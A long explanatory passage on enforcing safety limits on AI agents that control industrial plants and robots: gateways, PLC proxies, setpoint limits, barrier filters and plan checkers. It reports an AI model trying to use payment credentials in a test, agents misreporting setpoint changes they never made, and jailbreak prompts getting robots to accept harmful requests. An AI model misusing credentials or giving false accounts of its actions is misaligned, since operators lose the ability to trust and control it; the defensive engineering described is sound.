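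A language model scored these outcomes, though Zheng and colleagues checked a sample by hand and agreed with every score in it. Overly broad rules caused most of the wrongly stopped runs. When the team showed the rule-writing model what it had missed and let it revise the rules once, detection rose to 94.7%. The slowdown was small, between 1.9% and 8.4% on the workloads they timed.

In another test of 361 workplace tasks, an unprotected agent did something unsafe in 106, and ActPlane stopped 78 of those. Some of the unsafe actions it missed happened inside a separate service, such as a database, where the kernel hooks could not observe them. Bank transfers and setpoint changes pose the same problem, because the kernel can record that a program contacted the bank but not how much it asked the bank to pay. The kernel is better used to ensure that the agent's machine can contact only the gateway,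 which can read the amount.

The kernel part of ActPlane is about 1,800 lines of code, short enough for a person to review. But it relies on the Linux kernel, which is far larger than the operating system that Anderson judged too big to verify.

### Controllers that obey any sender

Many PLCs don't authenticate the sender of a command, as a bank does with a payment request. In February 2026 guidance quoted by MeriTalk, the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that many operators still use old industrial protocols that "lack basic authentication and integrity checks", although secure versions have existed for over two decades. Joe Saunders, chief executive of RunSafe Security, argues in Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* that a secure option is not enough while it remains too costly, complex or fragile to adopt at scale.

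If a programmable logic controller (PLC) cannot identify who sent a command, it cannot reject commands from an agent, so the check has to sit on the network in front of it. Medam and Quinelato (2026), in *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology*, design such a check for a car factory whose suppliers connect remotely. The factory's PLCs use Modbus, a common industrial protocol, and accept commands from anyone who can reach them.

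In this design, an identity server and a firewall control who may reach the PLC's part of the network, and a proxy then checks each Modbus command before passing it on. The proxy is needed because a supplier admitted to monitor a machine could otherwise use the same session to change its settings. It allows and logs commands that read values, and denies commands that write them, along with any command type its policy does not list. It answers a denied command with a standard Modbus error, so the sender doesn't have to wait for a timeout.

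An agent that controls something needs write access as well as read access. In Medam and Quinelato's second example, a battery storage site, the proxy accepts setpoint changes only from the control-room operator's role, and equipment vendors can only read. This rule could be adapted to give an agent its own role, with read access to the whole unit and write access to the few setpoints on its allowlist.

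The paper describes both examples but does not build or test them. The factory proxy also never receives commands from computers already inside the control zone, so an agent installed on an engineer's workstation there would bypass it. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with eight other agencies, describes language models as typically working on the business network, at Levels 4 and 5, possibly with data exported from the plant. An agent there has to cross the network boundary to reach a PLC, and the operator can put the proxy at that boundary.

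The boundary has to withstand a capable agent. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* describes a laboratory test by the consultancy Booz Allen in which AI models met all eight attack goals on a mock factory. Network segmentation slowed the models but did not stop them.

A check in the control application has better information than one in a proxy, because the supervisory server holds the operating mode and the history of manual changes. The server can also apply the same limits to operators and agents. But it can't check a command that goes straight to the PLC. The plant can block such commands with a firewall rule that lets only the supervisory server and a few named maintenance machines write to the PLC.

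### One write path, with its own credentials

Finding and blocking every path out of an agent's computer is difficult, as the guardscope results show. It is often easier to make the actuator reject everything not sent by the gateway.

Every payment has to pass through the check if only the gateway holds the bank's secret key, because the bank then rejects requests from any program the agent writes, whichever path they take. The key has to be stored on a machine, or at least under a user account, that the agent cannot read. Other payment keys must be out of the agent's reach too, since Claude Mythos 5 tried to use payment credentials in Anthropic's test. An old PLC accepts commands without a key, so the plant has to block the agent's network route to it.

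Read access should have separate credentials. An agent that forecasts cash flow needs the account history but not a key that can move money. In a plant, the operator can copy sensor readings to a server outside the control network, where the agent can read them without connecting to the PLC.

A write switch in the tool server is much weaker protection than separate credentials. In *IndustriConnect*, Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026) built adapters that translate a model's tool calls into three industrial protocols, with a setting that turns Modbus writing on or off. With writing off, the adapter refused the test write in all 30 trials. It also rejected the value 70,000, because a Modbus register can't hold a value above 65,535. That check only tests whether a value fits in the register, so it could still accept a dangerous temperature.

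Xavier and colleagues call the write switches "configuration controls, not authentication". Once someone turns writing on, every tool call runs with the adapter's full privileges, no matter who made it. The prototype has no permissions for individual users and no tamper-evident log. For real plants, they recommend permissions for each tool, a log of every write, authenticated connections to the equipment and human approval of safety-critical writes. They tested the adapters only on simulated equipment, so the results are weak evidence of how the adapters would work with live controllers.

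The agent also needs its own identity. If it logs in as an operator, the record cannot show which of them raised a temperature. The rule that stops an agent from overriding a recent manual change would also fail, because the engine could not distinguish manual changes from the agent's. A separate identity also lets staff cut off the agent without locking out the operator. The gateway should pass this identity along with each command. Medam and Quinelato's proxy receives only a network connection, so staff have to match it against another system's logs to find out who was using it.

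A credential can be valid but have a role that matches nothing in the policy, for example because a company has added a second agent without writing rules for it. Medam and Quinelato quarantine such a session and raise an alert. They found no requirement for this in the industrial security standards they checked.

The agent must not be able to edit the policy files. Medam and Quinelato let only administrators change them, log the text before and after each change, and regularly compare the files with an approved copy. ActPlane loads its main policy before the agent starts. The agent can add stricter rules for itself while it works, but the kernel rejects any change that would weaken the original ones. A coding agent may need particular care, because a company might keep its policy files in the same repository as the software the agent maintains. The gateway's code and its credential store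 need the same protection, because an agent that could change either one could bypass the policy without editing it.

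## Safe operating ranges for setpoints

A gateway on the only write path can stop any command, but it needs numeric limits to separate safe setpoints from unsafe ones. The first limits to set are a minimum and a maximum, but they would not stop an agent from raising the setpoint in quick steps within that range, as in the earlier example.

### Six limits on one setpoint

In the rules below, s is the proposed setpoint, c is the current one and b is a baseline, usually the value an operator last chose. "Abs" means the size of a difference regardless of its sign. The capital letters stand for numbers that the plant's engineers choose.

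| Limit | Rule | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute bounds | L ≤ s ≤ U | A value that the equipment or product cannot withstand |
| Step size | abs(s − c) ≤ D | A jolt from one large change |
| Hourly change | Sum of abs(change) over the past hour, including this one, ≤ H | A fast ramp or an oscillation made of small steps |
| Cumulative change | abs(s − b) ≤ C | A slow drift away from the operator's setting |
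| Waiting time | Time since the last change ≥ W | A second change before the first has taken effect |
| Lockout | Time since a person's last change ≥ T | An agent undoing what an operator has just done |

Suppose a vessel is at 65 °C and an agent is trying to reach 80 °C. The bounds are 55 and 85 °C, the largest step is 5 °C, the hourly limit is 10 °C, the cumulative limit is 12 °C and the waiting time is 20 minutes. The agent can move to 70 °C at 9:00 and 75 °C at 9:20. At 9:40 the engine refuses 80 °C, because that would bring the hour's changes to 15 °C. By 10:05 the hourly limit would permit the step, but the cumulative limit would not, because 80 °C is 15 °C above the baseline of 65 °C. The agent can go no higher than 77 °C until an operator sets a new baseline.

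Step limits mainly protect equipment. *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (2025) limits the rate of change because a language model might suggest settings that cause abrupt changes in torque and damage the actuators. The hourly limit adds up the size of every change, whether up or down. If an agent raises a setpoint by 5 °C and then lowers it by 5 °C, and does this four times in an hour, the changes total 40 °C and each one wears the valve, even though the setpoint ends where it began.

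The cumulative limit works only if its baseline stays fixed when the agent changes a setpoint. In Rosenthal (2026), *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, a language model set the target purities for a simulated distillation column every five minutes. After a 20% rise in feed flow at one operating point, the model adopted the disturbed plant's readings as its new targets in 6 of 10 runs, and kept moving the targets as the readings got worse. A safety check simulated the next 30 minutes for each proposal, and it passed the early steps because each was harmless by itself. A limit on the targets' distance from the specified purity could have stopped the drift at a point chosen by the engineers. An extra instruction to hold the specification also removed the drift in ten further runs, but the plant would then depend on the model following that instruction.

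The right waiting time depends on how quickly the process responds. Engineers measure this with a time constant, which is how long a simple process takes to complete about 63% of a change. If the time constant is three hours, only about 5% of the change has appeared after ten minutes. An agent that checks then may conclude that its command did nothing and send another, and the combined effect appears hours later.

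The lockout is needed because an operator may know something the agent does not. For example, the operator may have lowered a temperature because a technician is working nearby or a gasket looks worn, and no sensor detects either. The lockout in the *OpenKedge* rule described earlier lasts one hour. A fixed time can expire before the repair is finished, so a plant might instead keep the lockout in place until a person releases it, but then the agent stays idle whenever someone forgets to release it.

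### Where the numbers come from

The outermost limits come from the equipment and how the process behaves. A vessel has a design pressure, for example, and a reaction may speed up as it gets hotter. Inter Pipeline's presentation *Safe Operating Limits / Integrity Operating Windows* quotes an industry definition that bases safe operating limits on both. It also cites a US workplace safety rule that calls for employers to document safe upper and lower limits for temperatures, pressures, flows and compositions. An engineer setting up an agent should therefore be able to start from an existing document.

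Some damage is slower, and industry guidance in API's *Integrity Operating Windows* (2021) covers limits on the conditions that corrode or weaken equipment. Inspectioneering's *Integration of Integrity Operating Windows into Process Safety Management* (2020) describes critical, standard and informational limits. Equipment run beyond a critical limit typically deteriorates within hours to days. The less urgent limits may matter more with an agent in charge, because an agent that saves energy by running a pipe slightly too hot could keep doing so for months, while an operator might do it for an afternoon.

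In a hazard study, a team links limits to consequences by asking what would happen if each flow, temperature or level in the plant went too high or too low. Inter Pipeline said that the documented consequences of passing a safe limit should match such a study, and that not all of its facilities had completed one. At a facility without a completed study, the agent's range would be based partly on guesswork.

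The control programs contain further limits. *RISK* (2026) describes software that analyses PLC programs and extracts their actuator limits, rate constraints and interlocks. The software could help at an old plant with poor documentation, but it finds only limits that somebody programmed. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026), an agent runs a coating machine whose limits on ramp rate, thickness and run duration are project policy rather than machine interlocks. Someone has to add limits like these to the policy engine by hand.

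Operating history can narrow the range further, since conditions a plant has run in for years are probably safe. But operators usually change one thing and wait, so the record contains little evidence about faster changes or unusual combinations. New conditions need a more cautious range. *Autonomous Quantum Measurement with Agentic AI* (2026) gives its measurement agent numerical ceilings and a separate range for short, newly validated pilots.

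### The gap below the trip point

The trip point is the value at which protective equipment intervenes, for example by shutting off a heater. An agent's range should end well before the trip point, and preferably before the alarm that precedes it, so that operators do not get used to alarms the agent causes.

Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, simulate a chemical plant with a reactor and a distillation column, and give both the setpoint ranges open to an agent and the trip points. They measure the remaining margin to an upper limit as

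margin = (trip point − value) ÷ (trip point − normal value)

The margin is 1 at the normal value and 0 at the trip point. Applied to the top of each range, the formula gives:

| Variable | Normal value | Highest setpoint | First trip point | Gap | Margin left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor temperature | 335.7 K | 340 K | 348 K | 8 K | 0.65 |
| Reactor pressure | 3.0 bar | 3.4 bar | 4.0 bar | 0.6 bar | 0.60 |
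| Column pressure | 1.0 bar | 1.12 bar | 1.35 bar | 0.23 bar | 0.66 |

The numbers suit this simulation and are not recommendations for a real plant. The gap has to absorb overshoot, because the measured value often passes a new setpoint before it settles. In tests, the reactor temperature overshot by 6% of the change, so a move from 335.7 to 340 K would peak at about 340.3 K. That leaves more than 7 K below the 348 K trip point for sensor errors and disturbances. A heater stuck fully on still drove the simulated reactor to the trip point without any action by an agent, so the gap does not protect against every fault.

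In Rosenthal's tests, the target purity of the column's top product and the upper safety limit on that purity were both 0.99, which left no gap between them. After several kinds of disturbance, the purity settled between 0.00004 and 0.0006 above the limit under the ordinary controllers. The check blocked 590 of the agent's proposals, 534 of them because of this limit. At one operating point, it refused the first proposal, which was the specification itself, in all 50 runs. Every run ended there because the check had no earlier accepted target to use instead.

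The check was still useful. In 318 of the 590 cases, it replaced an off-target proposal with the specification. In another 221, it blocked the specification and replaced it with the same specification, which achieved nothing. Rosenthal's first suggested remedy, which he did not test, is to move the target slightly inside the limit, by more than the controllers' settling error. A large gap can reduce profit, because the most profitable conditions often lie close to a limit.

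### When two allowed values are unsafe together

Giving each setpoint its own range permits every combination of values within those ranges, including the worst one. *Adaptive Control of Scientific Instruments with Nonstationary Responses through Multimodal Agents* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem on real equipment. The agent tunes ion sources, which produce and accelerate charged particles for fusion experiments. Before each pulse, it proposes five settings, and a PLC applies them if they pass a fixed check.

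The PLC's permission settings supply the absolute bounds. Four of the settings also have limits on how far they may move between pulses, such as 5 kV for the acceleration voltage. The fifth is the suppression voltage, which holds back stray electrons, and its range depends on the acceleration voltage:

0.04 × acceleration voltage ≤ suppression voltage ≤ 0.10 × acceleration voltage

At an acceleration voltage of 40 kV, the suppression voltage may be from 1.6 to 4 kV, so 1.7 kV passes. If the agent raises the acceleration voltage to 45 kV, the minimum suppression voltage becomes 1.8 kV. The check then rejects the pair, even though the 5 kV step is within its own limit and the suppression voltage has not changed.

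Shi and colleagues also exclude combinations associated with past electrical breakdowns. The agent itself identifies these danger zones from the records, and the system keeps them fixed during each decision. A person should review the list, because the agent would loosen its own limits if it left out a zone.

*Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for automated laboratories, writes each such limit as a function h of all the process values x, where h(x) ≥ 0 when the process meets the limit. The safe set contains the states that meet every limit. For the minimum suppression voltage, h is the suppression voltage minus 4% of the acceleration voltage. Adding a limit can't enlarge the safe set, so engineers can write the limits one at a time.

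Many limits depend on the machine's current condition, or state. Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, collected commands that are acceptable in one state and dangerous in another:

| Command | Allow | Deny |
|---|---|---|
| Set machine speed to 100 RPM | Protective light curtain clear | Light curtain interrupted |
| Set mixer speed to 350 RPM | Tank 50% full | Tank 5% full |
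| Open the inlet valve | Tank 50% full | Tank 96% full |
| Switch the heater on | 40 °C | 92 °C |

A check that receives only the command must give both cases the same answer, so it gets one wrong. Taukoor and colleagues gave four small language models 15 such pairs. Without the state, none of the models reliably told the cases apart, even when given the rules. With the state, they got between 0 and 13 pairs right. A simple program that applied the rules necessarily got all 15 right, because the same rules defined the correct answers. The state must also still be true when the command takes effect. If a person interrupts the light curtain between the check and the write, the earlier approval is no longer valid.

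A process can also be within its limits but already heading out of them. Vyas and Mercangöz simulated a leak in a drum that supplies liquid to the distillation column. An agent lowered the drum's level setpoint within its permitted range, and the controller responded by drawing more liquid from the leaking drum. The plant shut down at about 23 minutes, compared with 46 minutes when no agent intervened. A rule against lowering the setpoint while the level was falling would have blocked the command. *Safe-SDL* makes the same distinction with its safety envelope, the region from which the system can be guaranteed to stay within its limits.

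Rules based on the plant's state can use only what its sensors measure. Shi and colleagues report three consecutive pulses with identical settings that produced currents of 41.5, 0 and 33.7 amperes, because surface and vacuum conditions inside the source had changed. Their check guarantees that every automatic command satisfies the written limits, but not the result of the command. Over 409 supervised pulses, the system extracted a beam 86.8% of the time.

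### Rejecting or clamping

When a requested setpoint is out of range, the engine can refuse it or clamp it to the nearest permitted value. For a setpoint s with simple lower and upper bounds L and U, the clamped value is min(max(s, L), U). With bounds of 55 and 85 °C, a request for 90 °C becomes 85 °C.

Clamping keeps the process moving in the requested direction, which helps when the agent is right to act but asks for too much. If a vessel is overheating and the agent requests a larger temperature cut than the step limit permits, clamping still makes the largest cut allowed, which is better than making none.

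Clamping can turn an obvious mistake into a plausible command. If an agent writes 800 °C when it means 80 °C, any check can detect the error, but clamping would send the vessel to 85 °C, the highest temperature permitted. Clamping also works badly with joint limits. In the ion source example, the engine could lower the acceleration voltage or raise the suppression voltage, and it cannot determine which change the agent needs.

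A related problem occurs when a controller's own output reaches a limit. Many controllers add up past errors and push harder the longer an error lasts. If a valve is already fully open, the sum can keep growing, and the controller holds the valve open long after it should have started closing. The controllers in *OperAItor* clamp their output and stop adding to the sum when that would push them further past the limit. An agent that isn't told its command was clamped can make a similar error and keep requesting more because the process seems not to respond.

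Shi and colleagues' system never alters a proposal. If a proposal violates a condition, the system rejects it and tells the agent which condition it violated. The agent can make up to three proposals in all before the system calls an operator. This suits an instrument that can wait between pulses. In a continuous process, the old setpoint stays in force while the agent tries again.

Rosenthal used a third method, replacing a rejected target with the last accepted one. When the agent's targets drifted, this kept the column from getting much worse, cutting the 95th-percentile error from 11.5 to 0.77. But the last accepted target had already drifted by the time the check intervened, so the column stayed off specification for the rest of the hour. Substituting the operator's baseline would avoid that, provided the baseline is still safe in the current state.

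A reasonable rule is to clamp a single setpoint when only the step is too large, and to reject values outside the absolute bounds or any joint limit.

### Fourteen runs on a working plant

*Narrow and Deep* tested limits of this kind on the Korea Institute of Energy Research's air-handling plant. The plant dries air in a rotating wheel of moisture-absorbing material, then cools, heats or humidifies it and supplies it to a test chamber. Several research groups use the plant every day.

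Every command went through the same checks in the same order. The software first checked that the setpoint was on the run's allowlist, then that the value was in the permitted range, and then that no person had written to the plant recently. The last check was against the plant's own limits for automated changes: absolute bounds, step size, hourly and cumulative change, and waiting time. The agent knew its goal but had to learn from refusals which setpoint it could use and what the limits were.

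| | Dew-point task | Temperature task |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Raise the dew point of the air leaving the chamber from below −24 °C to between −24 and −21 °C | Warm the chamber by 0.6 °C, with 0.3 to 0.9 °C counting as success |
| Permitted setpoint | Humidity, 3% to 7% | Supply-air temperature, 15 to 21 °C |
| Runs | 8 | 6 |
| Runs that reached the target band | 8 | 4 |
| Time from the first command | 15 to 21 minutes | 57 to 65 minutes |

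The agents reached the band in 12 of the 14 runs. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 did both tasks, and the closed model gpt-5.6-sol also did the dew-point task. In one of the two failed runs, the agent sent no command for about three hours. The test software ended the other after 41 minutes, when the agent had received five refusals in a row. Both failed runs started with the chamber warmer than it would normally settle, so they don't show whether the target was reachable.

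Over the 14 runs, 61 commands reached the checks, which accepted 36 and refused 25. Fifteen of the refused commands named a setpoint that was not on the allowlist, nine exceeded the cumulative limit and one exceeded the step limit. Two more commands named setpoints that the plant does not open for writing, and failed before they reached the checks.

Eleven of the 15 allowlist refusals were for the chilled-water setpoint. The plant's documentation, which the agent had been given, advises adjusting it together with the supply-air setpoint. These eleven requests were sensible but outside the agent's permissions, so the 25 refusals don't measure how many accidents were prevented. The refusals do show that an agent will try to change any setpoint it connects with its goal.

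The cumulative limit also restricted useful work. Each degree of supply-air setpoint warms the chamber by about 0.15 to 0.2 °C. The full range of 15 to 21 °C would therefore give a rise of 0.9 to 1.2 °C, but the cumulative limit allowed a change of only 3 °C:

3 × 0.15 = 0.45 °C
3 × 0.20 = 0.60 °C

An agent could expect a rise of roughly 0.5 °C, but the target was 0.6 °C. Success was still possible because the band began at 0.3 °C, which needed a change of only 1.5 to 2 °C. The run with five refusals ended because the agent kept asking for more after reaching the limit. Engineers can do this multiplication before a trial to check whether the limits leave enough room for the job.

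The same figures raise a doubt about the temperature results. The chamber's time constant was about three hours. With a simple lag and a single 3 °C change, a rise of 0.3 °C should take at least two hours, but the four successful runs reached it in about one. The chamber may respond faster than estimated, or something else may have been warming it. An agent was in charge in all 14 runs, so there is no run without one to compare them with.

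The agents' reports were less reliable than their actions. In at least four of the 14 runs, they reported setpoint changes they had not made. In the run with no commands, the agent described five changes and gave read-back values for four. Twice it noticed that the setpoint had not moved, and it blamed the plant. An operator relying on its messages would have believed that the chamber was under active control for three hours when nobody was adjusting it. For GLM-5.2, between 24% and 68% of the factual claims in a run were not supported by anything the agent had just been shown or had looked up. For gpt-5.6-sol, which read the plant's values at every turn, the share was 4% to 19%. The checking software's log had the correct record.

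Success in 12 of 14 runs is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 57% to 98%, even if all the runs are treated as alike, which they were not. The trial is even weaker evidence about rare accidents, because a system with a 10% chance of an accident in each run would still complete 14 runs without one about 23% of the time. The plant also tolerates mistakes well, since it handles air and responds over minutes or hours. Each run allowed changes to only one setpoint, so the trial did not test whether two permitted changes could be unsafe together. The absolute bounds, the hourly limit and the waiting time never caused a refusal, and no person wrote to the plant during a run, so the trial did not test the lockout.

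## Runtime filters for robots and other fast systems

Setpoint limits suit processes that take minutes or hours to respond, but a robot can hit someone within a fraction of a second. A speed that is harmless in open space may also be dangerous near a person, so a runtime filter checks each command against the machine's current state.

### Speed limits that depend on distance

Suppose a wheeled robot drives towards an obstacle at speed v. Its brakes respond after a delay τ and then slow it at a constant rate a. The robot covers a distance of vτ during the delay and v²/(2a) while braking, so it stops in time if the two add up to no more than the distance d to the obstacle:

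vτ + v²/(2a) ≤ d

Solving for the speed gives

v ≤ −aτ + √(a²τ² + 2ad)

With braking of 2 m/s², a delay of 0.1 s and an obstacle 0.5 m away, the speed limit is about 1.23 m/s. It rises to 2.64 m/s at a distance of 2 m and falls to 0.46 m/s at 0.1 m. A fixed limit of 1.23 m/s would slow the robot needlessly in open space and still let it hit something 0.1 m away. A fixed limit of 0.46 m/s would be safe at 0.1 m but would make the robot too slow at greater distances.

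The calculation assumes that the obstacle stands still. If a person walks towards the robot at 1 m/s, their movement also closes the gap while the robot brakes, so the speed limit at 0.5 m drops to about 0.54 m/s.

### Control barrier functions

A robot arm can move in many directions near many objects, so it needs a more general rule than one speed limit. Control engineers often use a control barrier function h(x), which, like the limits in *Safe-SDL*, is at least zero when the state x is safe. For collision avoidance, h can be the distance between the robot and the obstacle. The rule restricts how quickly h may fall:

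rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

Here α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. The rule allows h to fall quickly far from the obstacle, where h is large, but not at all at the boundary, where h is zero. A robot that starts in the safe set and always obeys the rule therefore stays there.

For the wheeled robot, h is the distance d, which falls at the speed v, so the rule becomes v ≤ αd. If α is 2 per second, the robot may approach at 1 m/s from 0.5 m away and at 0.2 m/s from 0.1 m away. Even if it always drives at this limit, the distance shrinks by the same fraction each second and never reaches zero.

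The filter applies this rule to each command. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual form, in which the filter finds the permitted command closest to the one the agent proposed. If the agent proposes moving forward at 1.5 m/s and sideways at 0.3 m/s when the obstacle is 0.5 m ahead, the filter reduces the forward speed to 1.0 m/s and keeps the sideways speed at 0.3 m/s. A command that already obeys the rule passes unchanged. Finding the closest command is a small optimization problem that a computer can solve in milliseconds.

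The simple version of the rule treats speed as something the robot can change instantly, which makes it too loose at long range:

| Distance to obstacle | Limit from the stopping condition | Limit from v ≤ αd, with α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 2.64 m/s | 4.00 m/s |
| 1 m | 1.81 m/s | 2.00 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 1.23 m/s | 1.00 m/s |
| 0.1 m | 0.46 m/s | 0.20 m/s |

Beyond 0.8 m, the barrier rule permits speeds from which this robot could not stop in time. An engineer can choose a smaller α or build the braking distance into the function, for example as h = d − vτ − v²/(2a). With the second option, the filter limits acceleration as well as speed.

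### The Simplex architecture

Unlike a barrier filter, which may adjust every command, the Simplex architecture leaves the agent's commands alone until they could make recovery impossible, and then takes control away. It pairs an untrusted controller, which performs well but can't be fully verified, with a simpler controller that engineers have verified. A monitor selects which one drives the machine. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) credits Simplex with pioneering this kind of override.

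The monitor has to switch while the trusted controller can still recover. The same wheeled robot, moving at 1.2 m/s with full braking as its trusted controller, needs 0.48 m to stop. If the monitor checks only every 0.05 s, the agent could accelerate at 2 m/s² until the next check. The robot would then cover another 0.06 m and reach 1.3 m/s, from which it needs 0.56 m to stop. The monitor therefore has to switch when the obstacle is about 0.62 m away.

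Engineers have to verify only the monitor and the trusted controller, which helps greatly when the agent is a neural network too large to analyse. But they must find a trusted action for every situation. Full braking suits a wheeled robot, but a drone has to hover or land. An overheating reactor needs cooling, and the monitor has to switch controllers before the reaction produces heat faster than the cooling can remove it. The monitor should also require a wider safety margin before it returns control to the agent, or the machine will switch back and forth between the two controllers.

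### What the guarantees assume

Each of these methods comes with a mathematical guarantee that holds only if the figures behind it are right. The stopping condition allowed 1.23 m/s at a distance of 0.5 m. One wrong assumption can make that speed unsafe:

| What differs from the assumptions | Space needed to stop from 1.23 m/s |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 m |
| The brakes are half as strong, perhaps because of a wet floor or a heavy load | 0.88 m |
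| The delay is 0.3 s instead of 0.1 s | 0.75 m |
| The sensor reads 0.1 m too far | 0.50 m, but only 0.40 m is available |
| The obstacle is a person approaching at 1 m/s | 1.21 m |

A barrier filter also requires at least one command that its rules permit. If two people approach a robot from opposite sides, every possible movement may break the rule for one of them.

Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, explains how the working system differs from the one assumed in the proof. The proof assumes a stationary hazard, exact measurements, a safe starting position and continuous correction. The working filter estimates the hazard's shape from a depth camera, holds each command for 0.05 s and updates the hazard's position only every fifth command. It also uses the gripper command to predict how the forearm will move, although the arm can reach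 the same gripper position with different joint movements. Agarwal therefore presents the fall in collisions as an experimental result that the proof does not guarantee.

If no command satisfies Agarwal's filter, the software runs the agent's original command and logs the event, so the filter gives no protection in the hardest cases. The filter in *Your Model Already Knows*, by Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), triggers an emergency stop instead, which is a better default for most robot arms.

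### Filters on vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements. It learns mainly by imitating recorded demonstrations, which do not guarantee that it will avoid an unfamiliar object. In 2026, several teams added barrier filters to such models without retraining them.

Huang and colleagues tested two models on a real arm, with an obstacle on the direct path to the goal. Each model tried each of two tasks 20 times. Without a filter, the arm hit the obstacle in every run. With a filter, it never did, but the models often failed to finish the task:

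| Tasks completed | π0.5, sponge into basket | π0.5, close drawer | GR00T N1.5, sponge into basket | GR00T N1.5, close drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter (always a collision) | 30% | 45% | 35% | 70% |
| Filter | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Filter, model trained on varied paths | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Filter, model trained on paths around obstacles | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

The corrections had pushed the arm into positions that the demonstrations never covered, and the model could not continue the task from there. Training on the same number of demonstrations with more varied paths largely solved the problem, but the filter was still necessary. Without it, the retrained π0.5 models in the sponge task avoided collisions in 80% and 65% of runs with familiar obstacles, and in only 50% and 35% with unfamiliar ones.

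An arm can also get stuck because the filter looks only one step ahead. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) explains that if an obstacle blocks the path, the closest safe command may hold the arm at the obstacle's edge. The paper proposes keeping the barrier rule but making the filter prefer safe commands that lead around the obstacle and back to the task. Vision-language-action models predict a short sequence of movements at a time, and the filter in *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) corrects the whole sequence together. In a real-world demonstration of this filter, the arm went around a bottle and finished its task.

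Moving obstacles are harder to avoid because the filter needs an up-to-date estimate of where they are. Some earlier filters located obstacles with a large vision model, which was so slow that they ran it only once, at the start. Park and colleagues simulated obstacles that moved during the task. Averaged over four groups of tasks, the robot collided in 76% of runs without a filter, 71% with a filter that had only the starting positions, and 27% with a filter that received updated positions at every step.

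The filter must identify the object the robot is supposed to touch, or it would block the task itself. It does this using the robot model's attention, the internal weights that show which parts of the image the model is using, and treats everything else as an obstacle. This method is fast, but it makes the check depend on the agent. If the model attends to the wrong object, the filter may not treat that object as an obstacle. The whole process takes 49 ms of the 50 ms available for each command, leaving almost no room for delay. The filter also protects only the gripper end of the arm, so the elbow or forearm could still hit something.

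Agarwal extended the protection to the wrist and forearm, using five egg-shaped volumes that must stay clear of a similar volume around the hazard. In simulations with still and moving hazards, the share of runs with a collision fell from 65.6% to 27.3%. Task completion barely changed, at 62.9% without the filter and 61.4% with it. A run counted as having a collision if the hazard was displaced by more than 1 mm, even if the robot had not touched it. The share of runs with recorded contact fell from 53.9% to 13.2%.

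Better cameras would not prevent all the remaining collisions. In the condition where the hazard moved farthest, the filter left a collision rate of 22.4% with camera estimates and 18.4% with the simulator's exact positions. The collisions that remain with exact positions must have other causes, such as errors in the motion model or contact with the unprotected upper arm. In six of 624 runs, the vision model named the wrong object, so the filter guarded that one instead. On a small physical arm, the filter cut runs with contact from 11 of 16 to 3 of 16, while completed tasks fell from 13 to 11. These reductions are useful, but a robot that touches a hazard in about one run in five needs more protection before it works beside people.

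### Filters on plans

A barrier filter would let a robot pour water over a laptop or park in front of an emergency exit, as long as it touched nothing on the way. To catch such harms, a filter has to examine the robot's plan before it is turned into movements.

RoboGuard, described in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025), screens a robot's plans in two stages. An engineer first supplies general rules, such as not harming anyone, and a description of the robot's functions. While the robot works, a separate language model uses these rules and a map of the places, objects and people the robot has found to write specific restrictions. It writes them in temporal logic, a formal language for what must always, never or eventually happen. This model never receives the user's request, so a malicious user cannot manipulate it directly. An ordinary program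 then checks the robot's plan against the restrictions and replaces any plan that breaks them.

The team tested RoboGuard on a wheeled robot whose plans came from GPT-4o, a much older model than today's best. The harmful requests included knocking a shelf onto a person, blocking an exit and finding a weapon. In simulation, an automated method for writing deceptive prompts got the unprotected robot to accept 92.3% of the requests. RoboGuard cut this to 2.3%, or 5.2% when the attacker could see the filter's internal state. In 35 attempts on the real robot, the attack always worked without RoboGuard and never worked with it, although with so few attempts the true failure rate could still be as high as about 8%. The robot still carried out all the harmless tasks.

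Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the final plan always obeys the restrictions, but as with VeriGuard's proofs, this doesn't show that the restrictions are right. In most failures, the language model had left out a needed restriction, for instance because it did not recognize that a hammer can be a weapon. When the team stopped the model from reasoning step by step before writing the restrictions, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. The map can also be incomplete. When the team told the robot to find a person and run into them, RoboGuard at first let the robot explore because the map contained no people, then added a restriction once the robot had detected someone.

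*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) checks an agent's actions against written rules instead of using a model for each decision. An engineer writes each rule with a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, one rule runs before every "pour" action and stops the agent unless the target is on a list of things that may get wet, so the agent can water a houseplant but can't pour water on a laptop.

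Wang and colleagues tested 12 rules on 250 dangerous household tasks for a simulated robot. Without the rules, the agent completed between 15% and 79% of the tasks in nine of the ten hazard categories. With them, it completed none. Completion of safe tasks fell slightly, from 58.6% to 54.3%, and checking the conditions took about a millisecond. But the team wrote the rules from descriptions of the benchmark's hazards, so the test gives little evidence of how well the rules would prevent dangers that nobody has described.

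Rules written by a language model, OpenAI's o1, caught about 71% of the dangerous household cases. One rule failed to flag heating a kettle full of wine as unsafe, and another banned all pouring, including watering plants. For a simulated car, the model wrote a rule to stop suddenly whenever an obstacle came within five metres, however fast the car was going. A car travelling at 30 km/h would have to brake immediately at about 7 m/s² to stop in that distance. The engineers' rule instead adjusted the distances for following, yielding and overtaking.

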